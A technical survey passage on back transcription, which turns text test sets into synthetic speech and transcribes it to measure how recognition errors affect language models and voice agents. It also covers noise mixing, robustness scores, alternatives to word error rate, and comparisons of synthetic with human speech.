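The tester needs the model's answer to the original text because a model may misunderstand a request even when every word is right, and the tester would otherwise blame the recogniser for that failure. Comparing the original text with the transcript shows which requests changed. Kubis and colleagues used MASSIVE, a public dataset of requests to voice assistants with 2,974 test requests. With one of their two synthetic voices and the recogniser Whisper, about 1,210 transcripts (41%) differed from the original text. The predicted intent went from right to wrong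 in only 134 of these cases.

### Why old datasets need no new labels

A label describes what the user wants, and reading the request aloud does not change that. The label for "email amy about lunch" is still correct when the transcript says "emmy", so nobody has to label the transcripts again. Nobody has to record speakers either, which is useful because most datasets for language systems contain only text.

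Some datasets mark slots by position, for example by tagging the second word as a person. If the recogniser drops or splits a word, the positions shift, so the tester has to compare the slot values instead.

*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that use software tools. The team converted 313 requests from Confetti, which tests whether a model calls the right tool with the right parameters, and 300 from When2Call, which tests whether it recognises when to call a tool at all. They replaced only the user's request with audio, leaving the earlier conversation in writing and keeping the tool descriptions, correct answers and scoring method. The team works at Dialpad, a company whose customers talk by phone, and argues that many firms already have labelled text logs they could convert in the same way.

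Generating the speech by machine saves work, but the spoken requests are only as natural as the written ones. People who type a request don't hesitate or correct themselves in the text, and a text-to-speech program reads out what it is given. Laskar and colleagues therefore call synthetic audio an optimistic stand-in for real calls. They expect a system that fails on synthetic audio to do worse on spontaneous speech.

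### What makes the test easy or hard

#### Voice and accent

Kubis and colleagues compared two text-to-speech programs, FastSpeech 2 and Tacotron 2, both trained on audiobook recordings by the same reader. When given Whisper's transcripts of the FastSpeech audio, the model misidentified 176 intents that it had got right on the original text, compared with 134 for Tacotron. The difference comes from the software, since the reader was the same.

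Testers can also choose an accent. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, had Microsoft's TTS service read 1,000 questions from each of three question-answering datasets in American, Indian, Filipino and Nigerian English, and transcribed the audio with Whisper large-v3. That makes 12,000 spoken questions. The word error rates were:

| Dataset | American | Indian | Filipino | Nigerian |
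|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9.4% | 11.0% | 10.6% | 14.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 13.6% | 14.1% | 13.8% | 17.1% |
| MuSiQue | 5.2% | 5.5% | 5.7% | 7.9% |

Whisper had the highest error rate on the Nigerian voice in all three datasets. But the choice of text mattered more than the accent, because the error rate was higher for the American voice on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions are full of names, than for the Nigerian voice on MuSiQue. Bao picked four female voices with a similar speaking style to keep other differences small, but each accent is represented by one voice, so the test cannot separate the effect of the accent from that voice's other traits.

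Voice cloning offers more variety. A cloning program imitates a speaker from a recorded sample, without further training. *Audio2Tool* (2026), a benchmark of spoken commands, cloned speakers from several public speech collections. It selected them by repeatedly adding the speaker who differed most from those already chosen, so that a small set would still cover a wide range of accents.

#### Background noise

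Synthetic speech is usually clearer than a real request from across a kitchen, so testers mix in noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how loud the speech is relative to the noise:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise)

P is the average power of each sound, and the result is in decibels. At 0 dB the speech and the noise are equally powerful, at 10 dB the speech has ten times the power, and at 20 dB a hundred times. To reach a chosen SNR, the tester multiplies the noise recording by

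g = √( P_speech / (P_noise · 10^(SNR/10)) )

and adds it to the speech. If the two recordings start out with equal power, an SNR of 10 dB requires g = 0.32.

Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues at Amazon used this method to match the known word error rate (WER) of real transcripts of MovieBot requests. They synthesised the requests in various voices and dialects, then added real background noise from conversations that annotators had marked as noise. They chose the signal-to-noise ratio at which the WER of the synthetic transcripts came close to that of the real ones.

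The simulated WER was fairly close to the real one, about 9% higher in relative terms, but the mix of errors differed. Deletions made up 58% of simulated errors but 33% of real ones, and insertions made up 5% instead of 19%. According to the Amazon team, real errors also come from sources other than noise, such as accents. To produce as many errors with noise alone, the tester must add so much that the recogniser sometimes outputs nothing.

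Because of these extra deletions, the simulated errors raised the rate of wrong intents by 110% compared with the reference text, while real recognition errors raised it by 58%. A tester who matches only the WER can therefore make the test too hard.

Ohashi and Higashinaka tried several noise levels, using Google's TTS and recogniser and a collection of 2,000 environmental sounds. Their figures show the same drift towards deletions:

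| SNR | WER | Substitutions | Insertions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 19.9% | 9.8% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 dB | 21.5% | 11.0% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
| 5 dB | 23.9% | 12.6% | 9.1% | 2.2% |
| 0 dB | 30.4% | 15.4% | 8.5% | 6.6% |

Deletions rose from 5% of all errors at 20 dB to 22% at 0 dB. Insertions hardly changed, so they probably have little to do with noise. Some may come from differences in how numbers are written.

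With a strong recogniser, moderate noise may make less difference. Laskar and colleagues added noise recorded in cars, buses, cafés and kitchens at signal-to-noise ratios of 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB, and measured WER with Whisper large-v3. For speech from Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro-TTS, WER was 4.9% without noise and 8.2% with both the faintest noise (20 dB) and the loudest (5 dB). It is unclear why faint noise raised WER but much louder noise did not raise it further. Tests labelled with four noise levels may therefore not have four levels of difficulty.

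#### The recogniser

In Kubis and colleagues' experiments, the choice of recogniser made the largest difference. With the FastSpeech voice, replacing Whisper with wav2vec 2.0 raised the number of spoiled intents from 176 to 543, or from 6% to 18% of all requests. Changing the voice changed the number by only 42. A test with an old or small recogniser will therefore make a language model look worse than it is in use.

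### An early comparison with other tests

Some of the first evidence that a round trip through speech is harder for language models than other changes to the text came from Liu and colleagues. Their toolkit LAUG (2020) includes four ways of altering user requests:

- Word edits replace words with synonyms, insert, swap or delete words, or exchange one slot value for another, such as "Liverpool" for "Cambridge".
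- Paraphrasing has a language model express the same intent and slots in new words.
- Speech recognition is a round trip through Google's TTS and the recogniser DeepSpeech2.
- Disfluency adds the stumbles of spontaneous speech, such as "um", repeated words and corrections ("Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge"), at rates taken from recorded telephone calls.

Annotators checked the quality of 1,000 altered requests of each kind. For the speech version, they judged whether the transcript sounded like the original and found 95% acceptable.

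Liu and colleagues tested five language-understanding models on MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about travel and bookings. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. BERT had the highest score on the original text, and CopyNet's score fell the most.

| Version of the test | Words changed | Slot values changed | BERT | CopyNet |
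|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 93.4 | 91.0 |
| Word edits | 16.0% | 36.3% | 91.0 | 85.3 |
| Paraphrasing | 74.4% | 13.3% | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| Speech recognition | 14.5% | 40.8% | 82.4 | 71.1 |
| Disfluency | 30.4% | 0.4% | 86.0 | 77.7 |

BERT lost 2.4 points on word edits and 11 on speech recognition, although both changed about the same share of words and slot values. This is probably because word edits replace one real place name with another, while the recogniser turns names into text that doesn't look like a name. The drop from speech recognition was this large even though LAUG accepts a misrecognised name, such as "lester", as the right answer when it appears in the transcript.

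Both the models and the recogniser behind these scores are long out of date. Kubis and colleagues' results with Whisper three years later suggest that better recognition helped with intents more than with slots. Intent accuracy fell from 88% to between 82% and 84%, while the F1 score for slots fell from 80 to 61 with either voice. The two studies used different data and scoring, so the figures are not directly comparable.

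### When the voice makes the mistake

Back transcription uses a text-to-speech (TTS) model and a speech recogniser, and either can cause an error. If the TTS model mispronounces a word, the recogniser may transcribe the audio correctly, but this will still count as a recognition error. In one of the harmful errors in Kubis and colleagues' FastSpeech data, "inr" was transcribed as "inner". The TTS model probably read the code for Indian rupees as a word, which few users would do.

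To find out how often this happens, they randomly sampled 10% of the requests that had changed in the round trip. An annotator listened to the synthetic audio and chose whether the original text or the transcript was closer to it, or "both", without knowing which text was which.

| Voice and recogniser | Sample | Audio closer to original | Both equally close | Audio closer to transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
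| Tacotron, Whisper | 121 | 73 | 29 | 19 |
| FastSpeech, Whisper | 115 | 66 | 33 | 16 |
| Tacotron, wav2vec 2.0 | 207 | 171 | 17 | 19 |
| FastSpeech, wav2vec 2.0 | 217 | 183 | 16 | 18 |

Kubis and colleagues conclude that the quality of the voices is acceptable, because in about 85% of the Whisper cases the audio matched the original at least as well as the transcript did. The last column is less reassuring. The voices were at fault about equally often with both recognisers, since the audio was much the same. But Whisper made fewer errors, so the voices' mistakes accounted for 14–16% of the changed requests, compared with 8–9% for wav2vec 2.0. Only about 60% of the differences in the Whisper data were clearly the recogniser's fault. As recognisers improve, faults in the synthetic voice will make up a larger share of what back transcription measures.

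The recogniser can also correct mistakes made by the synthetic voice. A TTS program might read the year 1984 as "one thousand nine hundred and eighty-four", and the recogniser might still write "1984". *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors* (2026) examines this problem in Chinese news texts. Even when instructed to transcribe word for word and not tidy up numbers, the recogniser sometimes rewrote units and names in their standard form. Such corrections do little harm to a test of language models, since the transcript is correct, but they make a low WER weak evidence that the voice read the text properly.

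Differences in notation also cause false alarms. *MGM-Omni* (2025), which measures the quality of a TTS system, points out that a recogniser may transcribe "5%" as "five percent" even though the voice read it correctly. It therefore compares the transcript with both the original text and a version with such expressions written out, and keeps the lower of the two error rates. That is the right rule for judging a voice, but in a robustness test the language model should still receive "five percent", because a real recogniser may produce it.

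### The cost, and a cheaper substitute

Synthesising and transcribing speech takes far more computing than looking up words in a table. Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues found that their confusion table and the audio method gave similar results overall, and recommended the table for reinforcement learning.

Speaking text aloud by machine and transcribing it can be combined with a confusion table, as Ohashi and Higashinaka did to train their reply-writing system. They synthesised speech from the 56,750 system replies in the MultiWOZ training data, added noise, transcribed the recordings and built the table from the transcripts.

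A single training run required 61,440 newly generated replies, slightly more than it took to build the table, so building the table for one run would hardly have been worth the effort. It saved work because the experiments used five random seeds and several noise levels. However, the table treats the synthetic voice's mispronunciations as recognition errors, and it has the weaknesses of any table of single words.

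### Toolkits since 2025

*Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (Shapira, Chazan and Cohen, 2025) introduces ENDow, a toolkit that automates the whole process. It takes any text dataset with expected answers, synthesises the audio, and makes several copies with echo and increasingly loud background sound. After transcription, it can repair selected errors, run the language model and plot its score against the word error rate (WER). Users can replace each component. The toolkit can also use synthetic speech for datasets that already have recordings, so that the tester controls the amount of noise.

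ENDow adds a repair step to plain back transcription. It aligns each transcript with its reference text and corrects only one type of word, such as nouns or names, leaving all other errors in place. If correcting the names restores most of the model's score, errors in the names caused most of the drop.

In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues used a small version of Whisper to transcribe one clean and five noisy versions of the audio. Some transcripts had a WER of up to 90%. They also applied seven kinds of repair, so each version of the audio yields one unrepaired and seven repaired sets of transcripts. Every dataset therefore has 48 versions with transcription errors and one without, and running four language models on all of them takes 196 passes through the data. Testing several noise levels is worth the extra computation because the ranking of models can depend on the noise level.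 On summaries, GPT-4o-mini did best at low noise, but the other models overtook it as the noise increased.

Laskar and colleagues have also published their code and converted data. They turned every request into speech with three text-to-speech programs from Google and OpenAI, using a male and a female voice for each. Two experts checked 300 clips and found that 97.7% of the clean ones and 94.3% of the noisy ones preserved the content. The code can pass the audio to a recogniser and then a text model, as in back transcription, or directly to a model that takes speech as input.

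In the second set-up, the choice of voice had a large effect. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 64.0 on the written Confetti requests and 59.2 on average on the spoken ones. It scored 64.0 with one of OpenAI's voices and 54.0 with one of Google's. OpenAI's voices may be clearer, as they also had the lowest WER with Whisper. Alternatively, a company's speech models may handle its own voices better. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Live did better with Google's voices, but its successor, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live, did not.

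Some failures on spoken requests may also be due to chance. Laskar and colleagues allowed some randomness in the models' answers where the settings permitted it, so a model that failed a spoken request might also have failed the written version on a second try. Bao set this randomness to the minimum. If a model's randomness can't be turned off, a tester can run the written requests twice and count how many answers change.

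## How should the damage done by recognition errors be measured?

The usual measure is the drop in the language model's accuracy from the reference texts to the transcripts. This is easy to explain, but answers that recognition errors happen to correct cancel out answers that they spoil, and some changes, such as from one wrong answer to another, don't affect accuracy at all.

### Three kinds of changed answer

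One of the models that Kubis and colleagues tested sorts requests into 18 domains, such as email, music and weather. It got 92% of the 2,974 test requests right from the reference text, and 88% after a round trip through the FastSpeech voice and Whisper. Comparing the two answers to each request shows three kinds of change:

| Change in the answer | Requests | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct to incorrect | 133 | Lowers it |
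| Incorrect to a different incorrect answer | 14 | None |
| Incorrect to correct | 16 | Raises it |

Accuracy fell by 133 − 16 = 117 requests, or 3.9 points, but 163 answers changed.

The 16 lucky corrections are of little use to a developer, because a misheard word happened to push the model towards the right answer and the next version of the recogniser may transcribe that word correctly. The 14 swaps between wrong answers matter if another program acts on the answer. Suppose the model always files "dim the lamp" under music, and a developer has added a rule that redirects the request to the lights. If a recognition error makes the model choose weather instead, the rule no longer corrects the mistake. Such swaps are more common when the model has to fill slots. With the same voice and recogniser, 227 of the 760 changed slot answers (30%) went from one wrong answer to another.

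The drop in accuracy from clean reference text to faulty transcripts can also shrink because the model has become worse on reference text. Ruan, Nechaev and colleagues, in *Towards an ASR error robust Spoken Language Understanding System*, trained a classifier for Alexa requests in several ways. Training it only on faulty transcripts made it 1.4% better than the baseline on transcripts but 3.8% worse on reference text. Their own method made it 4.4% better on transcripts and 0.9% better on reference text. Judged only by the gap between the two scores, the first model would look better, because its gap shrank more. Ruan and colleagues therefore accept a model as more robust only if its score on transcripts rises and its score on reference text does not fall.

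Gains can also cancel losses when a program repairs transcripts. Overall WER can improve while the program breaks sentences that the recogniser had right, as *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) warns.

### Scores built on the changed answers

Kubis and colleagues propose six scores, each measuring the share of answers that survive recognition. The digits in a score's name show which changes count against the model. The digit 1 stands for a change from correct to incorrect, 2 from one incorrect answer to another, and 3 from incorrect to correct. A plus sign means that a change to the correct answer counts in the model's favour instead.

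All six scores cover only requests whose transcript differs from the reference text. Where the two are identical, the model reads the same words twice and gives the same answer, so including those requests would only dilute the result. In the domain test, the published scores imply that about 1,150 transcripts differed. The model had answered 1,072 of these requests correctly from the reference text and 78 incorrectly. After recognition, 939 of the 1,072 were still correct, and 48 of the 78 had the same wrong answer as before. Three of the scores are then:

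| Score | Calculation | Result | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 939 / 1,072 | 87.6% | Checking whether a new version of the recogniser breaks requests that used to work |
| R123 | (939 + 48) / 1,150 | 85.8% | Other programs use the answer whether or not it is right, or the assistant should treat typed and spoken requests alike |
| R13+ | (939 + 16) / (1,072 + 16) | 87.8% | Testing the language model by itself |

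R13+ is closest to the ordinary fall in accuracy because it gives credit for lucky corrections and ignores swaps between wrong answers. The three scores are close here because the model was rarely wrong to begin with. For slots, R123 is 34% and R1 is 40%. Both are low partly because one wrong slot value makes the whole answer count as wrong, which Kubis and colleagues concede may be too strict.

Leaving out the identical transcripts gives a better idea of how much recognition errors reduce accuracy when they occur. On the 1,150 altered requests, accuracy fell from 93% to 83%, compared with a fall of 4 points over the whole test. But leaving them out also makes the scores harder to use for comparing recognisers. If an improved Whisper still made all 133 harmful errors but got 500 of the harmlessly altered requests exactly right, no answers would get worse, yet R1 would drop from 87.6% to 76.7%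 because the harmful errors would be a larger share of the remaining ones. Testers who compare recognisers should therefore also report the share of all requests with spoiled answers, which stays at 4.5% in this example.

### Why a change in F-score is harder to read

Accuracy moves in a predictable direction, but the F1 score, which is often used for slots, may not. F1 combines precision (the share of answers with a given label that are right) with recall (the share of true cases the model finds). One changed answer can raise one label's score and lower another's.

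Suppose a model wrongly labels a request as "alarm" and, after a recognition error, wrongly labels it as "weather". The true label is neither. "Alarm" now has one false positive fewer, so its precision rises, and "weather" has one more, so its precision falls. With made-up but plausible counts, the average can go up:

| Label | True positives | False positives | False negatives | F1 before | F1 after |
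|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 10, then 9 | 10 | 80.0 | 80.8 |
| Weather | 400 | 50, then 51 | 50 | 88.9 | 88.8 |
| Average | | | | 84.4 | 84.8 |

The average F1 has risen by 0.4 points because the rare label gains more than the common one loses, although the model still gets the request wrong. Adding up the counts for all labels before calculating a single F1 avoids this effect, but the result then doesn't reflect the swap, just as accuracy doesn't.

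Slots are also difficult to score because the recogniser may alter the words that the model is supposed to extract. In Ruan and colleagues' example, "amsterdam netherlands" becomes "amsterdam nether lands". The best a model can do is copy the split version, which standard scoring marks as wrong. Ruan and colleagues scored only slots whose words survived recognition. This leaves out the hardest cases, as the relabelling in LAUG does, and in some of their experiments F1 was higher on transcripts than on reference text.

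### Frequent errors and harmful errors

A developer who wants to fix the worst errors might start with the most common ones. Kubis and colleagues tested whether this is sensible. They described each difference between a transcript and its reference text as an edit that would repair it, such as "replace max with macs". They then fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability p that the answer changes from the edits present in the request:

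log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is 1 if the first edit occurs in the request and 0 if not, and β₁ measures how strongly that edit is associated with a changed answer. Sorting the edits by β ranks the errors by harm. Of the 20 most harmful errors, 14 were not among the 20 most frequent with the FastSpeech voice, and 16 were not with Tacotron.

"Mail" for "email" was one of the two most frequent errors with either voice but is on neither list of harmful errors, probably because the model understands both words. Those lists include "max" for "macs", "may" for "email" and "enlightening" for "lighting". Some errors are on both the frequent and the harmful lists, including "pm" for "p.m.", which a human reader would not call an error.

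The regression is a limited guide to which errors to fix. It ranks errors by the harm they do when they occur, and several of the top entries are misspelled names, such as "natie" for "naty", that can't have occurred often. A coefficient based on a few requests is unreliable, and fixing a rare error helps few users. This version of the ranking also treats all three kinds of change as harmful, including the lucky corrections.

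Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, measured harm more directly. They took 210 requests to tool-using agents and made several versions of each, changing one item at a time. In "Set the temperature to 22", for example, one version has "a" in place of "the" and another has "32" in place of "22". WER is the same for both. They counted the requests that the edit spoiled, subtracted those it happened to put right, and divided by 210. Separately, they ran synthetic recordings of 594 requests through three recognisers and checked which kinds of word the recognisers got wrong:

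| Kind of word | Net loss from one edit (points) | Transcripts with such an error | Of these, wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 25.7 | 42 | 20 (48%) |
| Number | 21.9 | 104 | 35 (34%) |
| Name | 17.1 | 128 | 37 (29%) |
| Word that indicates the action | 12.4 | 87 | 23 (26%) |
| Other slot value | 9.5 | 159 | 29 (18%) |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 | 201 | 19 (9%) |
| Other word | 1.4 | 236 | 17 (7%) |

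The most frequent errors were the least harmful. A lost or altered negation was the most dangerous error, but it was rare, so it accompanied about as many wrong actions as errors in function words. Errors in names accompanied the most wrong actions. Which errors to fix first therefore depends on whether the developer wants to reduce the total number of failures or avoid a particular kind, such as doing the opposite of what the user asked.

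The last two columns don't isolate the effect of each kind of word, since a transcript with several errors appears in several rows. The edits isolate it better, but they come from unusual requests, since each request had to allow every kind of edit. The losses are also surprisingly small. No model can recover "22" from "32", yet only 51 of the 210 number edits turned a correct action into a wrong one, presumably because many of the edits were milder than this example.

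### What WER misses

All seven kinds of edit in that experiment count as exactly one error in the WER, so WER does not distinguish between them. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) traces this objection to 2003 and notes that the ranking of recognisers can change with the metric. To measure the information WER misses, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted which edits would spoil an action and scored the predictions by ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the share of words changed, the type of edit, the length of the request and its source, they reached 0.62. Adding measures of similarity in meaning and a marker for important words raised this to 0.73, and adding the specific kind of word raised it to 0.78.

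Word error rate (WER) can be lower for the more harmful transcript. *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a recorded talk, in which the speaker ends a 12-word sentence with "you have not changed the story". One commercial recogniser dropped "not", for a WER of 8.3% (1/12). Another kept the sentence intact but added "Uh, well" at the start, for a WER of 16.7% (2/12).

WER is still a reasonable first filter between a good and a poor recogniser, but it is a weak way to choose between two good ones. Among the models in *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a set of Persian tests, those with lower WER did better on tasks that depend on the words, such as translation and intent detection. The link was much weaker for tasks that depend on tone of voice or cultural knowledge. In the study of tool-using agents, ranking the three recognisers by WER gave the same order as ranking them by correct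 actions.

#### Scoring the words that matter

The simplest alternative is to check only the important words. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses an entity error rate, the share of names and similar terms in which at least one word is wrong. Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceCodeBench*, extend this idea to values that software has to use exactly, such as phone numbers, file paths and order codes. They recorded 85 people reading 300 workplace texts that contain 1,482 such values, and calculate two scores:

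- Canonical Token/Entity Match (CTEM) is the share of values that one can recover from the transcript.
- Task Success Rate (TSR) is the share of recordings in which every value is recoverable.

Harmless formatting changes pass, such as writing "212 555 0104" without hyphens. Writing "500 micrograms" for "500 mg" fails, as does dropping the hyphens from a command option, an error that WER does not count because it ignores punctuation. The language model GPT-5.5 makes these judgments, which matched a human reviewer's in all 200 cases the team checked.

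TSR is much lower than CTEM because a single wrong value makes the whole recording count as a failure. The best recogniser, OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, recovered 91.8% of the values. With about five values per recording, it would get every value right in about 66% of recordings if its mistakes were independent (0.918⁴·⁹⁴ ≈ 0.66), which is close to its actual TSR of 68.7%. TSR is therefore comparable only between tests with a similar number of values per recording.

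AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro had the lowest WER of the 19 recognisers, at 4.3%, but came twelfth on CTEM. The rank correlation between WER and CTEM was −0.28, where −1 would mean that a lower WER always goes with a better score. Baumgartner and colleagues reported −0.73 in the first version of their paper. They have since added seven recognisers and changed the WER scoring to accept either the spoken or the written form of a value, so the strength of the link depends a good deal on how one calculates WER.

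In a separate run of the benchmark, Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench* (2026), GPT-Live-Transcribe and AssemblyAI's Universal-3.5 Pro got almost the same share of words right (94.1% and 94.5%), but their TSRs were 67.7% and 30.3%. On average, the recognisers in this run recovered 98–99% of dates, percentages and plain numbers, but only 46% of web addresses. By design, the benchmark contains many difficult values such as web addresses, so the gap between WER and usefulness is probably smaller for an assistant that mostly hears dates and amounts. CTEM and TSR also count a wrong dose and a misspelled name as one error each.

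#### Judging the change in meaning

A list of important words cannot cover everything, and it misses negations unless someone adds them. Gu and colleagues instead have a language model judge every difference between the transcript and the reference text. The program lines the two up, cuts them into short segments, and passes each differing segment to the model with the ten utterances before and after it. The model fills in a form about how the meaning changed and whether a reader could recover it from context, and fixed rules turn the answers into "consequential" or "inconsequential". The resulting Semantic Impact Error Rate (SIER) is calculated like WER, but only from errors in consequential segments:

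SIER = (word errors in consequential segments) / (words in the reference text)

The transcript without "not" has a SIER of 8.3%, and the one with "Uh, well" has 0%. Over two collections of lectures and talks, the recogniser that added these fillers had a lower SIER than the other (3.42% against 3.60%) despite a higher ordinary error rate (11.1% against 9.6%). The difference in SIER is too small to establish which is better, but comparing SIER with the ordinary error rate suggests that about two thirds of each system's errors did not harm the meaning. On 600 segments labelled by five people, the method reached an F1 of 84, compared with 75 when the same model judged the segments without the form.

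Whether an error matters also depends on the reader. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians whether errors in 298 patient utterances would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER and automatic measures of similarity in meaning were poor at separating harmless errors from serious ones. A language model with instructions tuned on the clinicians' ratings agreed with the final labels in 90% of 50 test cases. But the clinicians had agreed on only 79% of the utterances before discussing their differences, mostly because the line between no impact and minimal impact is hard to draw. A score based on such judgements is therefore uncertain too, even if the language model is consistent.

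#### Testing the program that reads the transcript

Another approach is to check whether a language model's answers change when it works from the transcript instead of the reference text. Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025) call their version the Answer Error Rate (AER) in *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models*. One language model writes questions about the reference text, a second answers them from the reference text and again from the transcript, and a third decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. AER is the share of questions whose two answers differ in meaning.

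On recordings from the European Parliament, Whisper's large version had about half the WER of its medium version (19.0% against 36.6%), but its AER was only slightly lower (43.5% against 47.4%). Pulikodan and colleagues suspect that all the recognisers fail on the same rare words and that the language model cannot repair them. Recognition errors probably don't cause all of the AER, though. On audiobooks, a recogniser with a WER of only 2.8% had an AER of 26.4%. Randomness in the language model's answers may account for part of that. The paper doesn't report a second run on the reference text, which would measure it.

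For voice agents, the most direct measure is whether the caller got what they wanted. Across the seven cascades in *EVA-Bench*, the share of important details that the recogniser got right correlated strongly with the share of tasks completed (r = 0.93). But seven systems is a small sample, and they differ in more than the recogniser. Two of them used the same recogniser, Deepgram's Nova-3, but one completed 61% of its tasks with GPT-5.4 and the other 47% with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

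*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) defines a score that helps separate the two parts. The score is the probability that an agent reaches the goal given that a recognition error occurred. Like R1, it leaves out conversations without errors, but it gives the agent credit for asking the caller to repeat something. The same paper also divides an agent's success rate in voice by its success rate in text, and treats a result below 0.7 as a sign that the agent is not ready for voice. Tests of robots use a similar ratio. These ratios make it easy to compare agents of different ability, but an agent that falls from 90% to 63% and one that falls from 30% to 21% both score 0.7, so the success rates need to appear next to the ratio.

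## How closely do simulated errors match those from recorded human speech?

Most of the transcripts behind the scores in the previous section came from synthetic voices or edited text. Such scores describe what users will experience only if people speaking to the same system would cause similar errors. Researchers often call their simulated errors "realistic", but the word can refer to at least four different things:

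- The number of errors is right if the WER is about as high as on real speech in the same setting.
- The kinds of error are right if dropped words, sound-alike words, misspelled names and so on occur in similar proportions.
- The places are right if the same requests go wrong, and the same words within them.
- The effect is right if the language system loses about as much as it would on transcripts of real speech.

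A simulation can match human speech on one measure but not on another. For example, Amazon's noisy synthetic requests had a WER close to that of real requests, but their transcripts contained too many deletions and caused too many intent errors. The effect on the interface matters most to a tester, because that is what a test should predict. Few researchers have checked it, because this requires human recordings of the same requests, an expense that simulation is meant to avoid.

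### Spoken questions in NoiseQA

Ravichander and colleagues compared synthetic and human speech using 1,190 questions about Wikipedia passages. They had Google's text-to-speech program read the questions in a US English voice and recorded three people reading them. Google's recogniser, set to US English, transcribed both versions, with a word error rate of 17% on the synthetic voice and 31% on the human readers.

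They then gave the transcripts to four question-answering models. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer. The last column divides the loss on synthetic speech by the loss on human speech.

| Model | Written questions | Synthetic speech | Human speech | Share of the loss that the simulation showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 66.4 | 57.6 | 39% |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.4 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 39% |
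| BERT | 84.7 | 77.0 | 67.1 | 44% |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 81.4 | 73.6 | 28% |

All four models lost more than twice as many points on human speech as in the simulation. The simulation was most misleading for RoBERTa, the most robust of the four, which lost 3 points there and 11 on human speech.

The share of characters the recogniser got wrong more than tripled, from 4.0% on synthetic speech to 13.0% on human speech, while the share of wrong words less than doubled. A misrecognised word was therefore further from the correct one, on average, when a person had spoken it.

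Ravichander and colleagues examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly when they were written but not when they were spoken. In 14 of them, the transcript was completely meaningless. The recogniser invented a name in 6, missed a name in 5, and replaced a word with a homophone in 2. Acronyms, possessives, tense and grammatical number caused one failure each. Another 7 transcripts differed from the original question only in punctuation. These categories cover 38 of the 50 questions. This is the only such sample, so it can't establish whether synthetic and human speech lead to different mixtures of errors.

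Punctuation matters a good deal for this comparison. As mentioned earlier, removing only the punctuation lowered BERT's F1 by 5.1 points, mostly because of the missing question mark. Both of BERT's speech results probably include this loss, since it doesn't depend on who is speaking. Subtracting it leaves a drop of 2.5 points from misheard words on synthetic speech and 12.4 on human speech. The subtraction is rough, because a missing question mark may do less harm to a question that is already garbled, but it suggests that the simulation captured only about a fifth of the damage from misheard words. Current recognisers write punctuation, so the comparison without the punctuation loss is probably more relevant now.

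One objection to the comparison is that the voices also differed in accent. The synthetic voice had a US accent, for which Google had optimised the recogniser, while two of the readers were Indian and one was Russian. NoiseQA partly addresses this by testing eight Google voices with American, British, Australian and Indian accents. BERT scored 73.7 and 74.5 with the two Indian voices and 70.6 with the worst of the eight, a British one. Changing the accent setting therefore narrows the gap to the human score of 67.1 but doesn't close it. The remaining gap may come from the readers' voices and from their microphones and rooms, which the researchers deliberately left uncontrolled.

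The four models ranked in the same order on synthetic speech as on human speech. BERT and RoBERTa were practically tied on the written questions, but RoBERTa led by 4.4 points on synthetic speech and 6.5 on human speech. Ravichander and colleagues recommend human recordings whenever possible, but consider a synthetic test good enough for choosing between models.

### Other tests with human readers

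Search systems show a similar gap. *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* (Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas, 2022) tested the step before question answering, in which a program looks for passages that may contain the answer. The study ran synthetic speech and recordings of four non-native English speakers through the same recogniser, wav2vec 2.0. On 700 questions in both versions, one of the first five passages contained the answer 39% of the time for the synthetic voice and 17% of the time for the human readers. The same program reached 66% on written questions from the full test set.

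Synthetic and human speech produced the same kinds of errors, mostly words split in the wrong place and names spelled as they sound, but the errors were much more common in human speech. Accent again explains only part of the difference. The WER was 21% for a synthetic American voice, 25% for a synthetic Indian voice and 44% for the Indian reader. Sidiropoulos and colleagues had even made the task easier for their readers by telling them to skip any question with a word they couldn't pronounce.

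The difference was smaller in a research competition on spoken booking conversations. For the *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)* (2022), teams built systems that keep track of what a customer wants, and the organisers tested them on synthetic speech, on people reading the same text, and on people paraphrasing it. According to *OLISIA* (2023), which describes one of the entries, every entry did worse on human readers than on the synthetic voice, with an average relative drop of 14%. Paraphrasing lowered performance by only another 3%.

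These percentages compare one kind of speech with another, so they don't show how much of the total loss in performance synthetic speech reproduced. *Are cascade dialogue state tracking models speaking out of turn* (2023) reports the figures needed to calculate this for one system. The system got every detail of the customer's request right in 47.5% of cases from the reference text, 31.4% from synthetic speech and 26.5% from human speech. Synthetic speech therefore reproduced about three quarters of the loss, much more than in NoiseQA. One possible reason is that this kind of scoring counts the whole answer as wrong if a single name is wrong, and recognisers often get names wrong in both synthetic and human speech.

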